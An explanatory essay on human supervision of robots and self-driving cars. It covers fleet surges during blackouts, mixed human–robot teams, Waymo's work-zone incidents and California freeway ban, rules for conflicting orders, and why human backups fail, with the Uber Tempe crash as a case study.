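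Many other problems, such as smoke, a network failure or a faulty software release, affect several machines at once. Fleets that share what they learn are especially vulnerable, because unsafe behavior learned by one robot can spread to the rest. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the risks of connecting humanoids. Missy Cummings, who ran the missile and drone experiments, told Axios that the San Francisco blackout was "not an edge case", since California often loses power (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

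For a shared problem, neglect time is irrelevant because every machine needs help at once. The limit is how long the last one can safely wait:

machines per person = safe waiting time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an aftershock makes the maps of all seven of a supervisor's robots useless, and each robot needs 1.5 minutes of her help. The last robot waits 9 minutes while she helps the other six. If a robot can safely wait only 5 minutes under a cracked ceiling, she can supervise only four (5 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 4.3, rounded down), although her ordinary fan-out is seven. With drones that have 2 minutes of spare battery, she can supervise only two. She could supervise more machines if they were safer to leave waiting, for instance if cars pulled over first.

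### Staffing for a surge

Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city, time of day and expected trips. This works for a busy Friday evening but not for a blackout, which has little to do with usual demand. A company should also estimate demand for each problem it can foresee that would affect many cars at once. Suppose 829 cars are driving through a blackout, each reaches a dark signal every three minutes, and each question takes an agent 30 seconds. If the cars send a question at every dark signal, they need 138 agents, nearly twice Waymo's worldwide number. If they send one at one signal in ten, they need 14. So reducing unnecessary questions can help far more than hiring, provided the company has tested that the cars can handle the signals without an answer. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials, which would also test the estimates.

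Agents should take the most dangerous request first, not the oldest. With 600 cars waiting and 140 answers a minute, a car blocking an ambulance would wait over four minutes if agents answered requests in order of arrival, but less than half a second if it were moved to the front of the queue. The car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance, so a call from a dispatcher should move it to the front. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a triage system for operational problems.

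When nobody is in danger, the supervisor can find the best order for helping machines by dividing the loss from each minute of a machine's delay by the minutes of help it needs, then starting with the highest score. If car A loses 100 units a minute and needs two minutes of help, it scores 50. If car B loses 30 units a minute and needs half a minute, it scores 60, so it should be helped first. Car A then loses 50 units while it waits, compared with the 60 that car B would lose if car A were helped first.

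The company should keep some staff in reserve. In the invented fleet, 50 of 70 agents (71%) are busy on an average day, which is about the level at which operators' performance dropped in the missile experiment. Holding 15 agents in reserve would leave the other 55 busy 91% of the time. To have that reserve and keep the regular team busy only 70% of the time, the company would need 87 agents. Separate staff should answer the emergency hotline, because the same surge that strands cars also makes dispatchers call. Cummings, quoted by the Cyprus Mail (2025), wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

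Extra staff won't always arrive in time, so the company also has to take cars off the road. If each car requests help twice as often, halving the number of moving cars brings demand back to normal. The company should stop accepting new trips as soon as waits for help pass a preset limit, such as one minute, and then have cars park nearby. Sending them all back to the depot is riskier, because they may have to pass more dark signals on the way and the depot may have no power. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after the surge began, and reports to the city peaked after that, so its cars needed to start parking much earlier.

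Regulators can make companies prepare for many cars getting stuck at once. Cummings and Koopman want extra permit conditions for large fleets, and SFMTA asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. California can now order a company to run fewer cars in an area, and its new reports on immobilised vehicles must include whether several got stuck at once, according to the California State Assembly paper. But in a blackout, a state order would probably arrive hours too late, so the limit should take cars off the road automatically.

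## Mixed teams of people and machines on the same site

Firefighters had to move a Waymo car during the San Francisco blackout, although they were not its supervisors and had not agreed to work with it. For a while, their work depended on the car, and they determined where it went next.

A mixed team consists of people and machines whose actions depend on one another, such as a firefighter and a robot that needs her to hold a door open. Sharing a site isn't enough, so a robot and a cleaner working on different floors aren't a team. Team size also differs from fan-out, since one robot may have to deal with five people who all want different things from it.

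### Four roles around one robot

| Role | What the person must know | Commands the machine should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Its goal, its mode, what it can't detect and who is near it | New goals, corrections, stops and takeovers |
| Co-worker, who does a job alongside it | Its next movement, how far it reaches and how it stops | Stop, wait, slow down or back away; small changes to the shared job |
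| Official with a right to give orders, such as a police officer or fire commander | How to stop it, how to keep it stopped and how to reach its supervisor | Stop, leave, keep out or take another route |
| Bystander | That it is moving, which way, and how to stop it | Stop |

A person can change roles within a minute. A firefighter who lifts one end of a beam while a robot lifts the other is acting as its co-worker. If she then orders everyone out of the building, she is acting as an official, and the order covers the robot too.

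The official's role is the hardest to design for. A police officer directing traffic has authority over a stretch of road, not over any particular machine, and may never have seen this one before. She has no time to learn how it works, so the machine has to respond to the signals she already uses.

Giving bystanders the right to stop a machine does little harm in most places, because a needless stop wastes a minute, while failing to stop could injure somebody. The right is riskier for a passenger in a driverless taxi when a stranger steps in front of it to threaten her. The car still must not run him over, but once it has a clear way out, it should be able to leave without his permission.

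### What operators add to a search

Rescue work is a good test of whether a human supervisor should be part of the team. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, report on 16 missions lasting ten hours in total. They modelled the missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies representing survivors.

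The researchers compared teams with and without an operator in only 12 of the 16 missions. The other four were earlier hour-long cave runs, all with an operator, which the researchers analysed afterwards. People drove the robots by hand for less than nine minutes of those four hours, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

The comparison took place over three days at a test site in Brisbane. Each mission lasted 30 minutes, with 16 hidden objects and usually three robots, two tracked and one four-legged. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, took part. Each day they ran the course once with full control and then once without being allowed to intervene. In both conditions, safety staff followed the robots and could press an emergency stop.

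| Six missions of each kind | With an operator's direction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 square metres | 15,937 square metres |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

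The operators drove by hand for only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the time, the robots moved by themselves while following an operator's directions, such as which region to search first. The operators clearly helped in one mission, where an added obstacle had narrowed a passage. The robots working alone got stuck there, but an operator on the same course got them through.

Some of the nine extra objects probably had nothing to do with steering. The label "without an operator" is misleading, because a person still had to check every detection in those missions. That person could only confirm detections that were already right. In the other missions, the operator could also correct an object's identity or position, and one operator attributed at least one point to such a correction. Allowing corrections in both conditions would have separated their value from the value of steering.

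The slower reviews may have the same cause, since corrections take time. The operators were also busy directing robots, and by the second run of the day they had already seen the course. Whatever the reason, the delay matters in a real search, because a picture of a survivor waits longer when the person who should look at it is directing a robot.

Robinson and colleagues also report a 34% reduction in safety events, after adjusting for running time. This reduction is meaningless because there were only five events, and the most even way to split five events between two conditions is three and two.

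The most useful finding, which bears on training, may be that operators trusted the robots more after watching them work alone, and said they would step in less. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the software took over and damaged the robots by rolling them over. Leaving the robots alone had mixed results. Without direction, they found all 16 objects four minutes sooner on one course, but took eleven and a half minutes longer to find 15 on another.

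### Fourteen minutes in the caves

A team from the University of Colorado had a similar experience in the competition's final, with one supervisor and four robots. *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, by Biggie and Heckman, describes two important interventions, which began 3 and 22 minutes into the hour and took 14 minutes in total. The software made all the decisions for the rest of the run.

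In the first intervention, the supervisor took a robot through a narrow cave that the software had avoided because a robot was more likely to get stuck there. In the second, the supervisor took a robot through fog because there was probably a large area beyond it. Biggie and Heckman say the two interventions significantly increased the area explored, but their poster gives no figure. There was also no second run without the interventions, so some of the robots might have reached those areas later by themselves.

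The software may have been right about the cave. The passage was risky, but the supervisor accepted the risk because a robot can't find survivors if it stays safe in a corridor. People should decide how much a robot is worth compared with a chance of finding a survivor, and they could make part of that decision beforehand by telling the software how many robots they are willing to lose. In the fog, however, the software might have been able to manage without help if it had better information about what was blocking the view.

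### Driverless trucks in mines

Search robots mostly work where there are few people, but in a large open-pit mine, driverless haul trucks weighing hundreds of tonnes share roads with human-driven graders, water carts and pickup trucks.

Mines manage mixed teams mainly by controlling who gets in. The driverless trucks work in a marked zone with barriers and controlled entrances. A driver needs a controller's permission to enter, and the vehicle must transmit its position so that the trucks' control system can keep them away from it. People on foot normally stay out unless the controller has stopped the trucks in that area. Everyone inside should therefore be a trained co-worker, not a bystander.

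People working near driverless trucks still need to know what the trucks will do next. In August 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia turned at an intersection and collided with an oncoming manned water cart. Both vehicles had permission to be there. The control system had the truck's route, but the state regulator's incident report found that the cart's driver hadn't known the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart too late to stop.

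A screen in the cab can show the planned routes of nearby autonomous trucks, but the driver also has to watch the road. A turn signal on the truck, or a rule that it waits for oncoming manned vehicles before turning, takes less of the driver's attention. One collision shows that people permitted to enter the area need some way to predict what the machines there will do, though it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

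### Waymo in the work zones

A public road has no gate, and road crews can't give every passing car a transmitter, so they put out cones and signs. These are in effect orders from people who may be out of sight. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to follow them during 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones |
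| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
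| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The spring dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account. The October and November counts come from the later recall filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The May pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist (2026) reports that it came a day after Waymo suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and flooded roads.

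Waymo said that the cars in the spring incidents failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better perception would fix the first fault, but a car with the second can detect every cone and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger in one of the May incidents said that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it.

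The June software update addressed both faults. It also made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone, which is sensible because slowing down helps even when detection is uncertain. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a work zone. But an earlier fix in April had been followed by the May incidents, and the June update was followed by more in November. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asked how the company was checking that its fixes worked, which was a very fair question by November.

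Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". At half a million trips a week, the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November come to about one in 260,000 trips, so they were rare by that measure, though most of those trips probably never used a freeway. But the incidents weren't isolated from one another, which matters more than their rarity to a crew working behind a row of cones. If a human driver misreads the cones, the next driver may well read them correctly, whereas every car running the same software may make the same mistake at the same place, as seven did on 18 May.

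### The traffic break

The incident on 6 November involved a traffic break, an order given without cones or signs. A highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the aim is usually to open a gap for people to clear debris or deal with an accident. He had no idea what was happening the first time he encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

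The Waymo car tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Anyone clearing the road ahead would have been relying on the gap in traffic. At 65 miles per hour, a car that gets past reaches a crew one kilometre ahead in 34 seconds.

Waymo's software can learn this manoeuvre, and presumably will. A better default would cover orders it hasn't learned. If an emergency vehicle with its lights on behaves oddly in front of the car, the car should slow down, stay behind it and ask a remote assistant what is happening. A human driver who does this sometimes loses a few minutes behind an officer who is only changing lanes.

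Officials in California can also give orders electronically. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and that officials can have a fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. An electronic order has a big advantage over a hand signal because the company can check who sent it. It suits a fire or a flood but is too slow for a traffic break, since a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes.

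### An officer the car could no longer see

One of the November recalls concerned an order given by hand signal. As AutoSpies describes the filing, officers were directing traffic at an intersection on 8 May when one of them waved a Waymo car to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

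So the car had read the signal correctly but was wrong about how long the order lasted. The software seems to have treated the stop as applying only while the officer was visible. Cars covered by a 2025 NHTSA recall made a similar mistake when they stopped for a school bus and set off before it had turned off its signals.

Some invented numbers show how weak a reason for moving this is. Suppose an officer holds a line of traffic for 40 seconds on average, and could release it at any moment. If a lorry hides her for three seconds, the chance that she has released the car in that time is:

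1 − exp(−3 ÷ 40) = 7%

There is a 93% chance that the order still applies. An empty intersection doesn't change that probability much, because officers often clear an intersection just before they send someone else through it. The car should wait until it detects a new signal, or until a remote assistant who can see the officer confirms that it may go.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, the day of the traffic break and six months after the collision. Waymo had not finished a remedy for the closed-lane fault when it announced that recall on 20 November, so it was keeping its cars off freeways.

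Hogan raises the harder problem that the person waving may not be a police officer. A car can handle much of this by treating "stop" and "go" differently. It can obey a signal to stop from almost anyone, since a false one usually does little harm. It should follow a wave through a red light only if there is good evidence that the person is directing traffic, such as a uniform, a position in the junction and other drivers obeying. Otherwise it should wait at the red light, as the law requires.

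### The ban and Waymo's safety record

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless freeway driving, which it said posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market that day, although the order applies only in California. Waymo continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The ban was still in force in the days after the recalls, and it lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults.

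Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. In June it claimed a thirteenfold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers, over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. By November it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury. These are the company's figures, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

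The claims could be entirely right without contradicting the DMV. Imagine a car that has a tenth of a human driver's risk on ordinary miles but 100 times the risk in work zones, and that one mile in 10,000 goes through a work zone. Its average risk is:

0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.11

A self-driving car could be 89% safer than a human driver overall and still endanger road crews. Nobody knows whether this is true of Waymo's cars. None of the 11 incidents so far involved a collision, but this is only mildly reassuring, because it is consistent with a true collision rate of almost one in four. It would help to know the rate of incursions per work zone passed, compared with the rate for human drivers, who also drive into work zones and sometimes kill people there, but none of the reports of the ban gives this figure.

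On balance the ban looks justified, because Waymo had already had two chances to fix the problem and the people at risk hadn't chosen to share a lane with its cars. The ban also does limited harm, since the service continues on ordinary streets.

### Who decides what

In the mine and on the freeway, several people make decisions about one machine, and problems start when nobody has settled who decides what. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for dividing those decisions. It sorts 361 requirements, collected from standards, regulations and papers, into 6 categories and 21 subcategories, and marks each subcategory as led by people, led by the robot or shared.

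Their treatment of failures is the most useful part here. The robot detects the failure and puts itself in a safe state, people usually choose the response, and both carry it out. Splitting the work by type of decision in this way is better than asking who is in charge overall. It can be extended to the roles above:

| Decision | Who makes it | In the damaged building |
|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | The robot, or anyone who notices | The robot reports that the floor is moving |
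| What job should it do? | The supervisor | Search the far end of the corridor |
| May it be in this place? | The official in charge of the site | The fire commander closes the stairwell |
| How close may it come to a person? | That person, within the machine's safety limits | A firefighter tells it to keep back |
| Should it stop? | Anyone | It stops in whatever way is safe for that machine |
| May it start again? | Whoever stopped it, or the official in charge | The firefighter says the corridor is clear |

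Existing requirements cover the last row least. Mavridou and colleagues tested their categories on another 448 requirements. Of the 809 requirements in the two collections, only 7 concern starting or restarting a system, 12 concern recovering from a failure, and 13 concern coordination between several people or machines. One of the few restart rules, from an industrial robot standard, allows a robot that has stopped because of a detected failure to resume only after a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace. A car waiting for a police officer needs much the same rule.

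The first collection draws heavily on aerospace. The second is broader, with manufacturing as its largest field. However, its researchers focused on English-language sources and Western standards, so they may have missed rules from elsewhere. The taxonomy also does not cover whose order prevails when two people disagree.

### Two people, one robot

Suppose the rescue robot is rolling down the corridor when a firefighter steps out of a doorway and shouts "stop". The robot stops. The supervisor in the van can't see the firefighter through the dust, assumes the robot is stuck, and presses "continue".

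Later the robot is holding up a beam with its arm. The firefighter working underneath tells it to stay. The supervisor sees on another camera that the ceiling is cracking and tells the robot to back out.

| Rule | "Stop", then "continue" | "Stay", then "back out" |
|---|---|---|
| The latest order wins | It drives at the firefighter | It drops the beam on her |
| The supervisor always wins | It drives at the firefighter | It drops the beam on her |
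| The most cautious order wins | It stays where it is | No answer, because both orders are cautious |
| Each person decides certain things | It waits for the firefighter to release it | It holds the beam while the fire commander decides |

The first two rules are simple to program but fail in both cases. Preferring caution is a good default for most machines and works in the first case, but in the second it isn't clear which order is the cautious one. Dividing the decisions works in both cases, though it requires more from the people and the software.

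The supervisor pressed "continue" only because she didn't know why the robot had halted in the corridor, so her screen should show "stopped by a person on site" rather than just "stopped". The firefighter may also walk off and forget to release the robot. A timer shouldn't release it automatically, for the same reason that a hidden police officer's order shouldn't expire. Instead, the supervisor should radio the fire commander, who can find out whether the corridor is clear and release the robot.

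The robot should hold still under the beam because it can back out later but can't put the beam back. Whoever is right about the order, the robot should immediately relay the supervisor's warning to the firefighter through its speaker while the commander decides. If the arm has only ten minutes of power left, the robot should tell the firefighter now, while she still has time to prop up the beam or get out.

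## Why supervisors fail to take over in time

A person who has to take over from a moving machine often has only a few seconds to do so, yet designers rely on that person to make an imperfect machine safe. They argue that if the machine fails, the supervisor will take control and prevent the harm. This works only if she is watching, notices the fault, understands it, knows who is in control, has enough time and still has the skill to take over.

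If each of the six holds 95% of the time when the earlier ones do, the backup works 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. At 90% each, it works 53% of the time.

| What must be true | How it fails | In the van |
|---|---|---|
| She is watching | Lapsed vigilance: attention fades during a long, uneventful watch | After 40 quiet minutes, a pale shape crosses her screen and she doesn't take it in |
| She notices the fault | Over-trust: she relies on the machine more than its record justifies | She sees the shape but assumes the robot will stop, as it always has |
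| She understands it | Lost situation awareness | She knows something is wrong, but not which corridor the robot is in |
| She knows who is in control | Mode confusion | She pushes the joypad while the robot is still driving itself |
| She has enough time | Late takeover: the right response comes after the last useful moment | She needs three seconds and has two |
| She still has the skill | Skill decay: an ability gets worse without use | She takes over in time and steers into the wall |

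These failures need different remedies, even though they can look identical on a recording, since each ends with the robot hitting something while a person sits at the controls. A loud alarm would rouse an inattentive supervisor, but it wouldn't tell her which corridor the robot was in. If she understood the situation but had only two seconds to respond, the robot should have been moving more slowly.

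### The hardest moments and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can create the very conditions in which a human backup fails. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection.
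2. The operator rarely controls the process by hand, so her skill declines. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target.
3. She has to take over when something has already gone wrong. She then needs more skill than usual and less to do, but she has less skill and more to do.
4. The designers installed the computer because it does the job better than she can, and then asked her to check that it is doing the job properly.

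The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over. That spending is hard to justify to a manager who bought the system to save on operators.

Good automation can also hide a fault until it is too late. If the rescue robot's left track starts to slip, its software can compensate by adjusting the steering, so the supervisor sees the robot driving straight. When the software can't correct any further, the robot suddenly veers into a wall. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual corrections and to fail obviously.

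She also noted that the operators of her day had often run their plants by hand before automation and still drew on that experience, which later generations would not have. This is a serious concern for robot supervision, since someone hired to watch twenty robots may never have driven one.

### What happens when the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions, and then had the program fail. People who had lost situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

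A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including this one, compared people working with more and less automation. As automation increased, routine performance improved (rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but performance after the automation failed got worse (−0.34), and so did situation awareness (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely once automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For the corridor robot, that would mean going from outlining a pale shape on the screen to deciding to drive over it.

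The awareness result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and several of the experiments found no decline. Given the doubts that Jamieson and Skraaning raise about complex systems, a laboratory correlation is not a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect in a collapsed building. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to test supervisors with the automation switched off, because a test of routine work would show only the automation's benefit.

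### Looking at the screen and still missing the fault

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Having the operator write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour limit does not apply to every task, because a busy road gives a person more to attend to than a steady dial. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that earlier studies of partly automated cars had mixed results. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and studies disagreed about whether it changed drivers' mental workload.

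A person can also watch attentively and still not act. In test-track experiments that Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Although they were looking straight at the obstacle, 21 of them (28%) hit it. The researchers had explained the car's limits, and reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and a camera that checks where people are looking wouldn't have detected this over-trust.

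### Wrong mode, wrong response

In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. Slides from SA Technologies, a firm that specialises in situation awareness, list a mode error as a possible cause. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

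Mode confusion differs from a general loss of situation awareness, although it soon causes one. A crew can know their position, height and destination and still be wrong about which mode the system is in. Designers can also easily create mode confusion by accident. If one joypad button means "slow down" when the supervisor is driving and "resume" when the robot is, a supervisor who thinks she is driving can press it to slow down and make the robot resume instead.

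### How long a takeover takes

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but study averages ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something unrelated to driving. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning.

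A car that gives its driver the average time to take over will give many drivers too little. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels nearly 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. The studies also typically measure the time until the driver first brakes or steers, and a driver can start steering before working out which way to go.

Supervisors need a long time to understand what a machine is doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She argues that an operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

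When a stopped robot requests help, a remote supervisor who has not been watching it has to find out where it is, what task it was doing, what it has already tried and who is nearby. The contractor who connected to the Cruise car while it was dragging a woman had about four seconds to do this. A replay of the last ten seconds would help, but it takes five seconds to watch even at double speed, so it is useful only if the machine is already in a safe state.

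### Which skills fade

Bainbridge stressed that operators lose fine control, such as judging how hard and when to act. Later evidence suggests that mental skills may fade faster. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that the aircraft's computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

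Airline pilots have far more manual experience than most robot supervisors, so this doesn't show that supervisors' joypad skills last. But it does suggest that practice should include working out what has gone wrong. Ten minutes of steering round traffic cones will improve a supervisor's steering, but it will teach her little about recognising when a robot's map is out of date.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

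At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a converted Volvo SUV, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
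| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, with the woman in the next lane |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
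| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 miles per hour |

The software detected the woman early but kept losing track of where she was going, because it discarded the record of her earlier movements each time it reclassified her. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. For most of those five seconds, it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

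Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software didn't warn her when the second began. If braking within its set limit could no longer prevent the crash, the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. This was worse than a lapse in vigilance, because she had chosen to do something else. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven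 it about 50,000 times.

The operator could take over quickly when she had a clear reason to, so lack of skill doesn't explain the crash. About 19 minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. The alert before the crash came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to use.

### How much time an attentive operator had

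The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It calculates that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This limit seems slightly too strict, because the NTSB apparently subtracted the car's full stopping time from the time to impact, and a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. On the NTSB's figures for speed and grip, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at a constant 44 miles per hour. The operator could therefore have braked up to 2.8 seconds after the bend, or about 2.5 seconds allowing for brake delay.

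That is close to the average takeover time in the driving studies. Uber's rules required the operator to keep her eyes on the road and her foot above the brake. An operator doing this should be faster than average, so the NTSB's conclusion that she would probably have had enough time is reasonable, though she would have had little time to spare.

The software could also have made the collision much slower by braking fully when it recognised the emergency. With 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 15 miles per hour instead of 39. A better design would have slowed down earlier, because an object near the car's path whose label keeps changing from "vehicle" to "other" is a reason for caution, even if this would cause some unnecessary slowing.

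### Uber's part in the failure

Uber had removed several protections that didn't depend on the operator's attention. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the Uber and Volvo radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, the automatic braking avoided the woman in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but tests by an independent British laboratory also suggested that the standard car would have avoided her or slowed considerably.

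About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators per car to one so that it could run more cars. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator now did this on a tablet, which was simpler but required her to look away from the road. She also had no colleague beside her who might have objected to the television show.

The car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and when they did, it was usually after a report of a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. That should have shown that the problem went beyond one person, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager or corporate safety division to act on it.

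The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The contributing factors are more useful to anyone arranging supervision, because another operator could have made the same mistake and the car still wouldn't have braked.

### Operators and robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

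Operators at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals in June 2015 were very busy, and they caused trouble in a different way. Robots from twenty-three teams had an hour to attempt eight disaster-response tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators couldn't see the robots directly, and DARPA deliberately disrupted the communication link. Three teams completed all eight. The winner, KAIST from South Korea, took just under 45 minutes.

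Many robots fell over, and videos of the falls became famous as proof of how clumsy robots were. But Atkeson and colleagues, from the team of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, gathered accounts from several teams and concluded that operators were responsible for much of the robots' good performance and also for many of the failures. MIT's robot, for instance, fell while getting out of its vehicle on the first day after its operators, experts who had built the system themselves, made a mode error by forgetting to switch off the driving software.

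Hardware and software failed too, and it is hard to assign percentages of blame. An operator's slip made MIT's robot fall, but the software was also at fault because it let the robot climb out with its driving controller still running. The teams were explaining their own failures and differed in robots, software and practice, so their accounts can't show how much any one interface choice helped.

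Some choices look sensible. Several teams let operators see a planned movement before the robot carried it out, and switch from broad commands, such as "turn this valve," to direct control of individual joints when the plan failed. Atkeson's team also made its robot monitor its own balance. In a rehearsal, the robot caught on a door frame while stepping sideways. Its software detected an unexpected force, delayed the next step and then froze the robot until an operator could help. Because the robot had already dealt with the urgent part, the operators had time to work out what was wrong.

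### The rescues nobody counts

Accident investigations give a biased picture of human backups because they start with cases in which the backup failed. When someone brakes in time, usually no investigator records it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes engineers for tending to treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove. It argues that this variability is indispensable, and that few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work without it.

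This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from Tempe that people are useless as supervisors. People do rescue machines. For example, the search robots that got through a narrowed passage needed an operator's help to do it. But designers need to know how often people succeed when they have only seconds, and the reply leaves that out.

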